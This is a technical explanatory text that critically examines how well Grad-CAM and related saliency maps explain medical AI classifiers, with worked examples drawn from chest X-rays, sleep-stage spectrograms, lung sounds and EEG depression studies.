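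The researchers turned each heat map into a region with a sharp edge and calculated its intersection over union with the outline. They also recorded whether the hottest point fell inside the outline, as in the pointing game. The human readers' best average overlap was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. This is a closer match than it may seem, because overlap falls quickly when a border moves. If one of two identical squares is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, their intersection over union is 0.67. When the readers marked a single point instead, they hit the outline more than 90% of the time for four findings, including pneumothorax.

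Overall, the maps did worse than the human readers. They scored higher in overlap on two findings, though this may be more because radiologists draw the borders of some findings loosely than because the maps were accurate. The team suspected that the coarse grid contributed to the generally poor results. When a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells is stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is more than 140 pixels across.

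Grad-CAM maps can also be compared with radiologists' eye movements. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps agreed with a radiologist's gaze about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. This "shuffled" type of measure usually gives less weight to places where people look on every image, so the average mask would gain little from it. But the analysis ignored which disease the map was for, and a radiologist's gaze, like an outline, doesn't show what a network used.

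### Two trainings, two maps

Arun and colleagues also tested whether a method produces similar maps for the same X-ray when the network changes. For repeatability, they trained Inception v3 twice on the same data and compared the two networks' maps. For reproducibility, they compared Inception v3's maps with DenseNet-121's. They measured similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index from the randomisation tests, and a method had to score above 0.5 to pass.

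Grad-CAM failed both tests on pneumothorax and passed both on pneumonia. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with SSIM scores of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. Two U-Nets reached 0.976 on pneumothorax, and two RetinaNets reached 0.802 on pneumonia. The U-Nets' score may be high partly because SSIM counts blank areas as complete agreement.

The pass mark of 0.5 is too low in some cases. For a different test, the team had measured how similar a method's maps were for randomly chosen pairs of X-rays. For Grad-CAM on pneumonia, the average was 0.542, so maps of two unrelated X-rays would usually pass as "repeatable". On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two training runs were barely more similar (0.643) than its maps of unrelated X-rays (0.631). On pneumonia, the difference was clear (0.836 against 0.646).

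Suppose, though, that two networks really do give different maps for the same X-ray. The attribution method may be at fault, or the networks may use different evidence. Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, so the tube and the disease often appear together. Take two simplified networks that receive one activation for the collapsed lung and one for the tube, both equal to 1:

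| | Weight on lung | Weight on tube | Score | Exact map (lung, tube) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Network B | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |

The two networks agree on every patient who has both signs or neither, but their maps have nothing in common. Both maps are correct. An attribution method that made the maps look alike would hide the most important difference between the networks, which affects their scores only when a patient has one sign without the other.

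Arun and colleagues accept that two networks need not have the same explanation, but consider some stability desirable. A hospital, for example, may want a retrained classifier to work for the same reasons as the old one. But a difference between two networks' maps does not show that either map is wrong, because the networks may rely on different parts of the image. To check, the experimenter could cover the tube and run both networks again. If only Network B's score falls, the maps differed because the networks did. If both scores fall equally, at least one map was wrong.

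Grad-CAM can also make a small difference between two networks look big simply because software enlarges its map. The team points out that a change in one cell of the 10 by 10 grid then spreads over a large patch.

Agreement proves even less. The average mask has perfect repeatability and reproducibility, since it is the same picture whichever network it accompanies.

### What overlap says about the network

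Arun and colleagues acknowledge that chest tubes limit their scoring, because much of a tube can lie outside the outlined pneumothorax. They give a similar example for pneumonia, where signs that an X-ray came from a portable machine suggest that the patient was already in hospital. If a classifier used such cues, a faithful map of it would score badly.

There are four possible situations, and an overlap score can't tell them apart:

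| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the lesion | High overlap | High or low overlap |
| Network uses the tube | Low overlap | High or low overlap |

A low score is consistent with three of the four cells, and so is a high one. The researchers who worked with CheXpert concluded that their low scores could be the fault of the classifiers, the attribution methods or both, and that nobody should use such maps to check whether a classifier relies on the right part of the image. The ambiguity of high scores matters more for safety. In the bottom-right cell, an unfaithful map may happen to cover the lesion while the network relies on the tube. A doctor who sees that map has good reason to trust a diagnosis that will fail on the next untreated patient.

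The pneumonia results show that a map can overlap well with a radiologist's outline without being faithful to the network. The average mask scored higher than seven of the eight methods, though it contains no information about any classifier. XRAI had the best overlap on both diseases but failed the weight randomisation test on both, while Grad-CAM passed. XRAI's maps also changed less than any other method's when the network's weights were randomised. For SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, maps from a network with random weights matched the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

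Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, found a similar result in a commercial prototype. They altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts identified fewer than 44.8% of the altered images correctly. The prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6%, but its heat map didn't change. A map that covered the lesion before the alteration would therefore still cover it, with the same overlap score, even though the diagnoses had got worse.

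Draelos and Carin argued that the overlap between the map and the radiologist's outline is informative about the network once the map is known to be faithful, which leaves only the left-hand column of the table. Grad-CAM on a network with pooling nearly meets this condition, but the coarse grid blurs the result. A simpler way to find out whether the pneumothorax classifiers relied on tubes would be to measure their accuracy on patients without a tube.

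### Later comparisons, and the use that overlap fits

Both chest X-ray comparisons used classifiers designed in the 2010s. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) suggests that larger networks don't reliably produce explanations with better localisation. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) tested maps of arm and shoulder X-rays against four criteria, including how accurately they locate abnormalities, and concluded that the maps are not trustworthy.

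Grad-CAM did worse still on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. Only one radiologist judged the maps, and the paper used Grad-CAM as the comparison for its own method, but the result is still strong evidence that these maps are unreliable for finding lesions. It doesn't show whether the ResNet had used the lesions at all.

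Newer evaluations tend to measure alignment with human annotations separately from faithfulness to the model. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of datasets and software for testing visual explanations, has measures for each. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* evaluates maps for brain scans and chest X-rays by how well the maps' intensity tracks the model's predictions, which requires no outline.

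A radiologist's outline is the right standard when the software's job is to locate the disease, for instance to direct a radiologist's eye to a small pneumothorax or to draft an outline for an annotator to correct. The map then has to show where the disease is, and it doesn't matter how the classifier reached its answer. A fair test compares the map with the average mask, which shows how well a user could do without looking at the X-ray, and with a second radiologist's outline, which shows how well a good reader does.

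To locate disease on chest X-rays, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for that task, which beat every attribution method in their overlap tests. But training such a network requires outlines, and their pneumothorax training set had 1,931 X-rays with the disease for radiologists to outline. Grad-CAM needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, so it may be worth using to locate a disease that nobody has outlined, provided that someone first checks a sample of the maps against a radiologist's marks.

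## Sleep stages and lung sounds: reading a frequency band off a spectrogram

Researchers who work with recorded signals rarely have an expert's outline of the relevant region to compare with a Grad-CAM map, so they compare the map with known physiology instead. Choi, Oh and Ahn (2026), in *Neural network architectures and normalization techniques for automated sleep stage classification*, did this for a network that assigns short stretches of mouse brain activity to sleep stages. They interpreted its maps as showing theta frequencies for rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, low frequencies for non-REM sleep and high frequencies for waking, as a sleep researcher would expect. They take this match as a sign that the network uses these frequencies, but a map can show the expected band even if the network relies on something else.

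### The sleep maps

The recordings and the network's design come from AccuSleep, a sleep-scoring program that Barger, Frye and colleagues (2019) presented in *Robust, automated sleep scoring by a compact neural network*. Each mouse had one electrode over the hippocampus for the EEG and another in the neck muscles for the electromyogram (EMG), which records muscle activity. Human scorers recognise REM sleep by slack muscles and a high ratio of theta (6 to 8 Hz in mice) to delta (1 to 4 Hz). The muscles are also slack in non-REM sleep, but the ratio is low. When the mouse is awake, its muscles are tense and its brain waves are fast and weak.

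Choi and colleagues turned each recording into a picture made up mainly of an EEG spectrogram. The spectrogram keeps every frequency bin (the smallest step on the frequency axis) from 0 to 20 Hz and every second bin from 20 to 50 Hz. At its high-frequency end, they attached a strip showing the overall strength of the muscle signal. The network processes the picture with three convolutional blocks, each ending in max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of cells. These feed a fully connected layer of 128 units, followed by a final layer for the three sleep stages. When trained and tested on the same mouse, the network agreed with the experts' labels for 91.9% of the stretches.

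The claim about bands rests on one figure, which shows representative stretches of each stage with maps from the first, second and last convolutional layers. The recordings contain 200 hours of sleep and waking, or about 288,000 stretches of 2.5 seconds, but Choi and colleagues report no average over them. A stretch of REM sleep chosen as representative is also likely to have clear theta waves. Choi and colleagues did not remove any band to see whether the predictions changed.

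### Two studies of lung sounds

*Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Automatic Detection of Lung Diseases* (Saky, Islam and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about breathing sounds. The researchers trained a network on about 1,200 recordings to distinguish asthma, bronchial disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), pneumonia and healthy lungs. It classified 91.21% of 182 test recordings correctly. They report that the Grad-CAM maps for asthma, bronchial disease and COPD consistently emphasised 400 to 2,000 Hz, a band they link to wheezes and crackles, while the maps for healthy lungs were diffuse.

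Xu, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Deep Learning Approach for COPD Automated Detection*, compared COPD only with healthy lungs. They describe recurring hot spots in the low to middle frequencies of the COPD maps and interpret them as signs of wheezing.

| Study | Input | Band read off the maps | Evidence given | Band removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | EEG spectrogram, 0–50 Hz, plus muscle strip | Theta for REM, low for non-REM, high for waking | Representative stretches of each stage, three layers | No |
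| Saky and colleagues | Spectrogram with 128 bands | 400–2,000 Hz for three diseases | One asthma recording shown | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Spectrogram with 80 bands | Low to middle for COPD | One figure for each class, summary numbers for five recordings | No |

Both lung studies use the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them and so gives low frequencies more room than high ones.

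### The height of a row

A Grad-CAM map can't locate a frequency band more finely than the rows of its grid allow. If a spectrogram has 128 frequency bins from 0 to 30 Hz and the network halves the grid five times, as many image classifiers do, the map has 128/32 = 4 rows of 7.5 Hz each. The bottom row covers delta and nearly all of theta, and the next covers the rest of theta, all of alpha and the start of beta.

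Enlarging the map makes this harder to see. Bilinear interpolation blends values between the centres of the rows, which lie at 3.75, 11.25, 18.75 and 26.25 Hz. If only the second row is hot, the enlarged map has 30% of the full heat at 6 Hz and 57% at 8 Hz, so the colour runs from alpha well into theta. None of the four centres lies between 4 and 8 Hz, so the map can't have a separate peak in the theta band, even if the network uses only theta.

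For the lung sounds, the mel scale changes the sum. A common version of it converts a frequency $f$ in hertz to

$$m=2595\,\log_{10}\!\Big(1+\frac{f}{700}\Big)$$

Saky and colleagues sampled their recordings at 16 kHz, so the spectrogram can reach 8,000 Hz. On the mel scale, the band from 400 to 2,000 Hz takes up about 36% of the picture's height. They don't state how much the network shrinks the grid. A 32-fold reduction would leave four rows, covering 0–614, 614–1,768, 1,768–3,934 and 3,934–8,000 Hz. If only the second row were active, the enlarged heat map would fall to zero at about 260 and 2,680 Hz and stay at or above half its peak between about 614 and 1,768 Hz. The reported limits of 400 and 2,000 Hz lie on the faded edges of such a patch, so a single active row could have produced the whole finding. An eightfold reduction would leave 16 rows, and the limits would then be more informative.

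The same calculation for the sleep network needs some assumptions, because Choi and colleagues give neither the bin width nor the size of the pooling steps. If each pooling step halves the grid, the filters are three bins tall, and the map comes from the third convolution before its own pooling step, then two halvings precede the map and each row covers four bins. A cell's receptive field is larger than its row, growing from 3 bins after the first convolution to 4 after pooling, 8 after the second convolution, 10 after pooling again, and 18 after the third convolution.

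| Bin width (Hz) | Row height below 20 Hz (Hz) | Row height above 20 Hz (Hz) | Receptive field below 20 Hz (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

A stretch of 2.5 seconds can separate frequencies about 1/2.5 = 0.4 Hz apart, so the middle line is a reasonable guess if each column of the spectrogram comes from a single stretch. The rows are then fine enough to place a warm stripe at 6 to 8 Hz. However, a cell centred on 7 Hz responds to everything from 3.4 to 10.6 Hz, including the top of the delta band. The pattern that activated the cell might therefore lie several hertz from the stripe, which would only mark the cell's position.

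Above 20 Hz the bins are twice as far apart, so under the same assumptions any cell centred above about 43 Hz also responds to the muscle strip. If the network recognised waking from tense neck muscles, as a human scorer does, a faithful map would be warm at the high-frequency end. Someone who read the vertical axis as brain-wave frequency would mistake this for fast EEG activity.

High frequencies in this EEG may not come from the brain, even below the strip. Choi and colleagues inspected the stretches with the largest amplitudes and found that most of the artefacts were muscle activity that had leaked into the EEG. They kept these stretches because such contamination is common and might help the network generalise. This is sensible for training a classifier, but it makes the waking band harder to interpret.

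### A stripe looks the same at any height

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each whole feature map, so it can colour places that the network ignores. Spectrograms are especially vulnerable to this because the same convolutional filter may respond equally to different frequencies. A cat and a dog look different in a photograph, so different filters respond to them, but steady waves at 3 Hz and 7 Hz both appear as horizontal stripes on a spectrogram. If one filter responds equally to both, the network can tell delta from theta only by the stripe's row. The sleep network's fully connected layer can use the row because it has a separate weight for every cell, but Grad-CAM averages those weights over each map.

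Suppose a single feature map has one row for each band, and the network adds up the weighted rows to get its score for REM sleep. Theta raises the score and delta lowers it, as in the theta-to-delta ratio.

| | Delta | Theta | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight for REM | −3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | −18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

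The REM score is 20 − 18 = 2, and theta is the only band that raises it. The weights average 0.25, so the Grad-CAM map is a quarter of the activations. Delta has the highest value on the map because its activation is largest, even though it strongly lowers the REM score. HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each cell, would highlight only theta.

Saky and colleagues' network can have the same fault. It flattens the frequency rows of its last feature maps and passes them to a bidirectional recurrent layer, which can also weight each row differently.

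Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026) offer some evidence in *Aggregating XAI-based explanations to identify spectral–spatial patterns* that Grad-CAM misses narrow bands in practice. They trained networks to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using pictures with electrodes on one axis and frequencies from 4 to 30 Hz on the other. They averaged the explanation maps over all the training recordings of each class and compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP. LIME hides random pieces of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs according to their average contributions.

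| Pair of methods | Correlation, Alzheimer's | Correlation, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | 0.641 | 0.379 |
| LIME and Grad-CAM | −0.027 | −0.181 |
| SHAP and Grad-CAM | −0.052 | −0.142 |

For healthy people, LIME and SHAP both highlighted a region around 5 to 9 Hz that was largely absent from the Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM instead showed broad stripes across many frequencies at particular electrodes. Its maps were also the least stable of the three when the team trained the network on different groups of people. For the healthy class, the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was 0.253, compared with 0.520 for LIME.

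A coarse grid probably isn't the main reason, because the frequency axis had 106 steps and each cell would cover about 1 Hz after two halvings. Rejer and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM captures the broader patterns that deep layers learn for whole electrodes. The averaging may also be responsible, because fully connected layers follow the feature maps in this network too. HiResCAM maps of the same network would help decide between these explanations. LIME and SHAP are not known to be right either, but LIME at least measures how the output changes when parts of the input are removed.

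### Pooling and the receptive field

Global average pooling removes the averaging fault, but it also discards which row a stripe was in. The network can still distinguish 3 Hz from 7 Hz if its cells also respond to other cues, such as the stripe's distance from the bottom edge of the picture or the position of another stripe.

Cells in deep layers can easily do this. In the 32-fold example, suppose each of the five blocks has one convolution with filters three bins tall. Extending the sum used for the sleep network gives a receptive field of 22 bins after the third pooling step, 46 after the fourth and 94 after the fifth. That last field covers 94 of 128 bins, or about 22 of the 30 Hz. A warm cell in the alpha row may therefore be responding to the contrast between delta and beta, in which case the label "alpha" would be wrong even though the cell's contribution to the score would be exact.

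Saky and colleagues also trained a version of their network with global average pooling in place of the recurrent layer and the attention step after it. Accuracy fell from 91.21% to 83.52%, which they attribute to the loss of long-range timing. But pooling also removes the distinction between frequency rows, so part of the drop may come from lost frequency information. If so, the original network weighted the same sound differently at different frequencies, which is when Grad-CAM's averaging does harm. The experiment can't separate the two losses, but a version that pools over time and keeps the frequency rows would.

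### Loud bands

In most natural signals, energy is spread unevenly across frequencies. Rejer and colleagues first included EEG activity below 4 Hz (the delta band), but it dominated the pictures even after they took logarithms to compress the differences. They removed it to make the other bands easier to see, and stress that this doesn't mean delta is irrelevant to Alzheimer's disease.

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight, so it can highlight only regions where filters are active. In a spectrogram, those are often the regions with the most energy. A map that mainly follows energy will highlight whichever band is loudest. Because physiologists identify sleep stages and lung sounds partly by their loudest bands, such a map looks physiologically meaningful even though it shows nothing about how the network made its decision.

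Choi and colleagues print spectrograms beside the raw signals. In these spectrograms, theta is prominent during REM sleep, low frequencies dominate non-REM sleep, and muscle activity is strong at high frequencies during waking. They read the same three patterns off the Grad-CAM maps. A reader could have listed these bands from the spectrograms alone, without training a network.

In the lung-disease study, Saky and colleagues support their Grad-CAM finding with integrated gradients, which highlighted 300 to 1,500 Hz for asthma and COPD. They call the agreement between their methods compelling evidence that the network decides in a physiologically meaningful way. But integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, here silence or an all-zero spectrogram. A loud band can therefore stand out in the maps from both methods, so their agreement does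 little to rule out loudness as the explanation.

Rejer and colleagues found that the important regions generally did not coincide with the highest power in the averaged pictures, and often lay where power was relatively low. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely the maps follow energy for each network. They can do this simply by correlating each map with its own spectrogram and reporting the result beside the claim about the band. The correlation would serve the same purpose as the average mask in the chest X-ray comparison.

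### Quiet bands

Weak activity in a frequency band can also be evidence for a sleep stage. Scorers identify REM sleep partly by weak delta activity and low muscle tone. In the example above, if delta falls from 6 to 0 while theta stays at 5, the drop in delta alone raises the REM score from 2 to 20.

Neither kind of map shows this. HiResCAM gives 20 for theta and nothing elsewhere, both before and after the change. Before the change, delta's contribution was −18, which the positive-part step set to zero. Afterwards it is zero because delta's activation is zero. In the Grad-CAM map, the hottest band switches from delta to theta, so a reader would wrongly credit theta with the rise in the score.

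A network can also learn filters that respond to low energy, especially when researchers standardise the input so that weak energy becomes a negative number. A missing band may then produce a high activation and a warm stripe, so a warm stripe over the theta band could mean that theta waves were strong or that they were absent. To tell which, the reader has to check the underlying spectrogram, and preferably also raise and lower the energy in that band and record how the score changes.

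### A network without a frequency axis

Xu and colleagues used ECAPA-TDNN, a type of network that engineers designed to recognise speakers. It convolves over time alone. According to their description of the layers, the input has 80 frequency bands at each of $T$ moments, and the first convolution turns it into 1,024 feature maps with one value per moment. At moment $t$, filter $k$ computes, leaving out a rescaling step,

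$$A_t^k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_{f=1}^{80}\sum_{s=-2}^{2}w_{f,s}^k\,x_{f,t+s}\Big)$$

Here $x_{f,t}$ is the energy in band $f$ at time $t$. The sum runs over all 80 bands, so the result is indexed by time but not by frequency. The same is true of the later convolutions' outputs. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of these feature maps, with one weight per map, so it produces $T$ numbers, one per time step.

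If a filter gives the same weight to bands at 300 Hz and 1,500 Hz, a moment with three units of energy in the lower band and none in the upper gives the same activation as the reverse. Grad-CAM cannot recover which band held the energy. When the software stretches the strip over the spectrogram, every frequency at a given moment gets the same heat.

The map from this network can't locate a frequency band unless the code differs from the published layers. Xu and colleagues correctly introduce their maps as highlighting "time regions", but then describe hot spots in low to middle bands. The vertical pattern may come from the spectrogram showing through the colours. They describe the bright regions of the COPD spectrogram as mostly confined to lower frequencies, and a translucent strip laid over such a picture would look hottest there. Or the software may have put the 1,024 feature maps on the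 vertical axis, in which case height in the picture is only the filter number.

The numbers they report don't support a difference between the classes either. They write that activation was relatively higher and more stable for COPD, and give the maximum of the map for five recordings. If the label 1 means COPD, as is usual, the three COPD maxima (0.0052, 0.0058 and 0.0047) average 0.0052, and the two healthy maxima (0.0049 and 0.0059) average 0.0054. Five recordings are too few for either ordering to mean much.

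The classifier's poor performance is a further reason for caution. In the confusion matrix, the network classified 87 of 106 COPD samples and three of five healthy ones correctly, an accuracy of 81.1%. Answering "COPD" every time would have given 95.5%. Elsewhere the paper reports an accuracy of 90.86%, but in a comparison of two ways of handling the class imbalance, the AUROC was between 52% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the network barely separates patients from healthy people, even a perfect Grad-CAM map of it could not show which frequencies distinguish the two groups.

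Gradient × input could recover the frequency axis, because the input still has 80 bands and the method gives a value for each band at each moment. It has the weaknesses that the randomisation tests exposed, but it can give different values for 300 and 1,500 Hz.

### What the match with physiology is worth

The sleep researchers' interpretation may well be right. Experts assigned the stages by theta, delta and muscle tone, so a network that matches their labels about 92% of the time must use these features or closely related ones. The maps also differed between stages, as they should. Their agreement with physiology is some evidence for the interpretation, since a waking map with all its heat at 2 Hz would have counted against it.

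A map that is warm at theta during REM sleep is weak evidence that the network uses theta, because a network that never uses it would produce much the same map. Such a network could label a stretch as waking if the muscles are tense, as non-REM if they are slack and delta is strong, and as REM if they are slack and delta is weak. Theta is the strongest band left in the spectrogram during REM sleep, so a map that follows energy would still be warm there.

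Choi and colleagues' results give this alternative some support. Their spectrogram network performed worst on REM sleep. When it was trained and tested on the same mouse without rescaling the input, its F1 score for REM, which combines precision and recall, was 88.0%, compared with 93.6% and 94.8% for two networks that read the raw signals. Choi and colleagues suggest that one of the likely reasons is that theta activity may not show well enough in stretches of only 2.5 seconds. If theta was hard to detect in the spectrogram, it was less useful for identifying REM, which fits poorly with the claim that the network recognised REM by theta. But the low score could have other causes, such as the rarity of REM sleep, which makes up about 10% of the recordings.

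Some invented probabilities show how little the map settles. Suppose that, before seeing it, a reader thinks it equally likely that the network uses theta and that it works by elimination. If it uses theta, the chance of a warm theta stripe is 90%. If it works by elimination, the chance is 80%, because the map follows energy. After seeing the stripe, the reader should put the probability that the network uses theta at

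$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8}\approx0.53$$

The map has raised it from 50% to 53%. Ten such maps from similar stretches of REM sleep would add little more, because the same energy would produce all of them.

To tell the two explanations apart, one can remove the theta band from REM recordings and run the network again, as a later section describes for machine sounds. The REM score should fall if the network uses theta and barely change if it works by elimination. If a clear fall has a 90% chance under the first explanation and a 10% chance under the second, observing one would raise the probability that the network uses theta from 50% to 90%. Removing another band of the same width and similar energy would show whether any damage to the spectrogram has the same effect. Xu and colleagues recommend such frequency masking for future work and acknowledge that Grad-CAM does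 not establish causal importance.

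## Depression from raw brain waves: taking the spectrum of highlighted stretches

A network can also read the EEG as raw voltage over time instead of a spectrogram. Its Grad-CAM map then has no frequency axis and can mark only moments and electrodes, so researchers have to infer any frequency band afterwards. In *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response*, Olbrich, Jaworska and colleagues (2026) cut out the marked stretches and calculated which frequencies they contained. They did this for two classifiers, one that separates people with major depression from healthy people and one that predicts which patients will improve on SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors), the usual first choice of antidepressant. The team names alpha activity as the key marker in both.

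### The networks and the alpha finding

The team pooled six sets of recordings from Germany, the Czech Republic and Canada, covering 146 healthy people and 203 patients, all resting with their eyes closed. They kept the ten electrodes that every laboratory had used, filtered the signal to 0.5–45 Hz and cut it into 2-second segments. At 250 measurements per second, each segment is a 10-by-500 grid of numbers. A network with six convolutional layers classified each segment, and a person counted as correctly classified if the network got at least half of their segments right.

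Patients counted as responders if their depression score fell by more than half during treatment. On people not seen in training, the network's accuracy averaged 67.5% for diagnosis and 79% for predicting response to SSRIs. The test sets had only 40 and 20 people, respectively. An accuracy of 79% means about 16 correct answers out of 20, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

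To find the frequencies, Olbrich and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps, rescaled them and kept the stretches with values above 0.3, a cut-off they took from work on images. For each stretch, they calculated a Fourier spectrum, which gives the signal's power at each frequency, and then averaged the spectra over the test subjects. The highest peak lay between 8 and 12 Hz at almost every electrode. They conclude that this band matters most for both classifications.

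The article is less clear about where on the head this alpha activity lies. For the response to SSRIs, the running text names electrodes F3 and F7, on the left of the forehead. A figure caption names F7 and F4, and the discussion singles out F4, which is on the right. The discrepancy matters because the discussion links the finding to earlier work on differences in alpha between the two sides of the head.

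### What a marked stretch contains

The spectrum of a marked stretch shows which frequencies are strong in the signal there, and these may not be the frequencies the network used. Suppose a steady 10 Hz wave with an amplitude of 20 microvolts runs through a whole segment, and a 40 Hz burst of 2 microvolts lasts for half a second. The network responds only to the burst, and a faithful map marks exactly that half second. Power grows with the square of the amplitude, so the marked stretch has 100 times as much power at 10 Hz as at 40 Hz. Its spectrum therefore peaks in the alpha band, even though the network does not respond to the 10 Hz wave.

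Any stretch of these recordings is also likely to show an alpha peak, because the alpha rhythm is strongest when a person is awake with closed eyes. Apart from such peaks, EEG power falls as frequency rises. If it falls with the square of the frequency, power is 100 times as high at 4 Hz as at 40 Hz, so almost any stretch looks rich in low frequencies, whether or not the map highlighted it.

Cutting out short stretches also blurs the spectrum. A stretch of $T$ seconds gives a spectrum in steps of $1/T$ hertz. The full 2 seconds therefore give steps of 0.5 Hz, but a quarter of a second gives steps of 4 Hz, the whole width of the theta band. The values then fall at 4, 8, 12 and 16 Hz, with none between 8 and 12 Hz, the edges of the alpha band. A pure 10 Hz wave in such a stretch spreads over at least 6 to 14 Hz. If the marked stretches are much longer, they take up most of the segment, and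 their spectrum is close to that of the whole recording.

The maps are also open to doubt because the team averaged them over all six convolutional layers. Filters in the first layer span two neighbouring time points, 4 milliseconds apart, while one cycle of a 10 Hz alpha wave lasts 100 milliseconds. These filters can respond to the voltage level or to how steeply it changes, but they can't pick out alpha waves. In earlier tests on images, Grad-CAM was least reliable in the shallow layers.

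### The missing controls, and one that points elsewhere

The simplest control is to calculate the same spectra for the unmarked stretches. In the example above, alpha would be equally strong inside and outside the marked half second, and only the power at 40 Hz would differ. Another control is to shuffle the maps, so that the map of one segment is laid over the signal of another. Shuffling preserves the number and length of the marked stretches, and therefore the blurring, but removes the link between map and signal. If the alpha peak is unchanged after shuffling, it is not evidence about the network. The main text of the article reports neither control.

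Both can miss a band that the network uses, though. If alpha runs steadily through a segment and the network uses all of it, marked and unmarked stretches may look alike. The more direct test is to filter the band out of the input and run the network again. *Novel Approach Explains Spatio-Spectral Interactions in Raw Electroencephalogram Deep Learning Classifiers* does this by setting one band at one electrode to zero at a time.

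Olbrich and colleagues ran one filtering experiment, in which they lowered the upper limit of the input from 45 to 30 Hz. Even with alpha intact, accuracy for the response to SSRIs dropped from 79% to 55%, close to guessing. Accuracy for the diagnosis fell from 67.5% to 65%, a difference of one person in 40.

For the response to SSRIs, the study's most direct evidence about frequency points to 30–45 Hz, not alpha. The article doesn't state whether the team retrained the network on the filtered signals. If they did, alpha and everything else below 30 Hz was not enough for the new network to do the task. If they didn't, the original network may have done worse because the filtered input was unfamiliar. The drop in accuracy amounts to about five people, and a different network, EEGNet, reached just 55% with the 45 Hz limit. So the experiment doesn't establish that the classifier relied on 30–45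 Hz, but it is hard to reconcile with alpha being the main marker. The team says it is unclear whether the lost information came from the brain or from muscles, which are active in the same range.

Their comparison with older methods supports the same conclusion. They gave ten standard algorithms the power in five bands, including alpha, along with the alpha peak frequency and measures of connectivity. The best predicted the response to SSRIs with 60.3% accuracy. Alpha power alone therefore can't account for much of the prediction, although a network could still use something subtler, such as the shape or timing of alpha waves.

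### Dividing the score among frequencies

There is no need to infer the band from marked stretches, because gradient × input can be split among frequencies directly. Let $x_n$ be the voltage at moment $n$ and $g_n$ the gradient of the class score for that voltage, so that moment $n$ receives $x_n g_n$. The discrete Fourier transform turns the $N$ voltages into one complex number for each frequency:

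$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

The size of $X_k$ gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the crests. $G_k$ is the same transform of the gradients. Writing each voltage as a sum of waves and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_n x_n g_n=\sum_n g_n\,\frac1N\sum_k X_k\,e^{2\pi i kn/N}=\frac1N\sum_k X_k\,\overline{G_k}$$

where the bar stands for the complex conjugate, which reverses the angle. All frequencies except zero and the highest occur twice in the sum, at $k$ and $N-k$, and each pair adds up to the real number $\tfrac2N\mathrm{Re}(X_k\overline{G_k})$. Adding these numbers over a band gives the band's contribution, and the contributions of all bands add up exactly to the total of gradient × input. The transform covers the whole segment, so a 2-second recording keeps its steps of 0.5 Hz.

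Suppose four voltages taken within one second are (5, −1, −3, −1). This signal is the sum of a 1 Hz wave (4, 0, −4, 0) and a 2 Hz wave (1, −1, 1, −1). If the gradients are (0.75, −1, 1.25, −1), multiplying each voltage by its gradient gives 3.75, 1, −3.75 and 1, which add up to 2.

| | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, $X_k$ | 8 | 4 |
| Share of the signal's energy | 89% | 11% |
| Gradient, $G_k$ | −0.5 | 4 |
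| Contribution | −2 | 4 |

The contributions also add up to 2. Someone who looked only at the signal's spectrum would pick the 1 Hz wave, which has eight times the energy of the other wave but counts against the class. The products over time are just as misleading, because the largest one falls on the crest of the 1 Hz wave.

### The spectrum of an explanation

A different method takes the spectrum of the explanation itself, rather than of the EEG stretches it highlights. Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2021), in *A Gradient-based Spectral Explainability Method for EEG Deep Learning Classifiers*, did this for a network that assigns sleep stages from raw EEG. They computed relevance scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and then examined the frequencies in those scores. They found that delta, beta and gamma were the most important bands overall, and that age and sex affected the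 results for most bands and sleep stages.

This is an improvement on the spectrum of the signal, because the scores at least come from the network. But multiplying two waves changes their frequency. If the signal and the gradient are both 10 Hz waves with their crests aligned, their product is

$$\cos^2(2\pi\cdot10\,t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot20\,t)$$

and its spectrum has peaks at 0 and 20 Hz, with nothing at 10 Hz. A network that uses alpha would then seem to use beta. In the Fourier identity, the whole contribution stays at 10 Hz.

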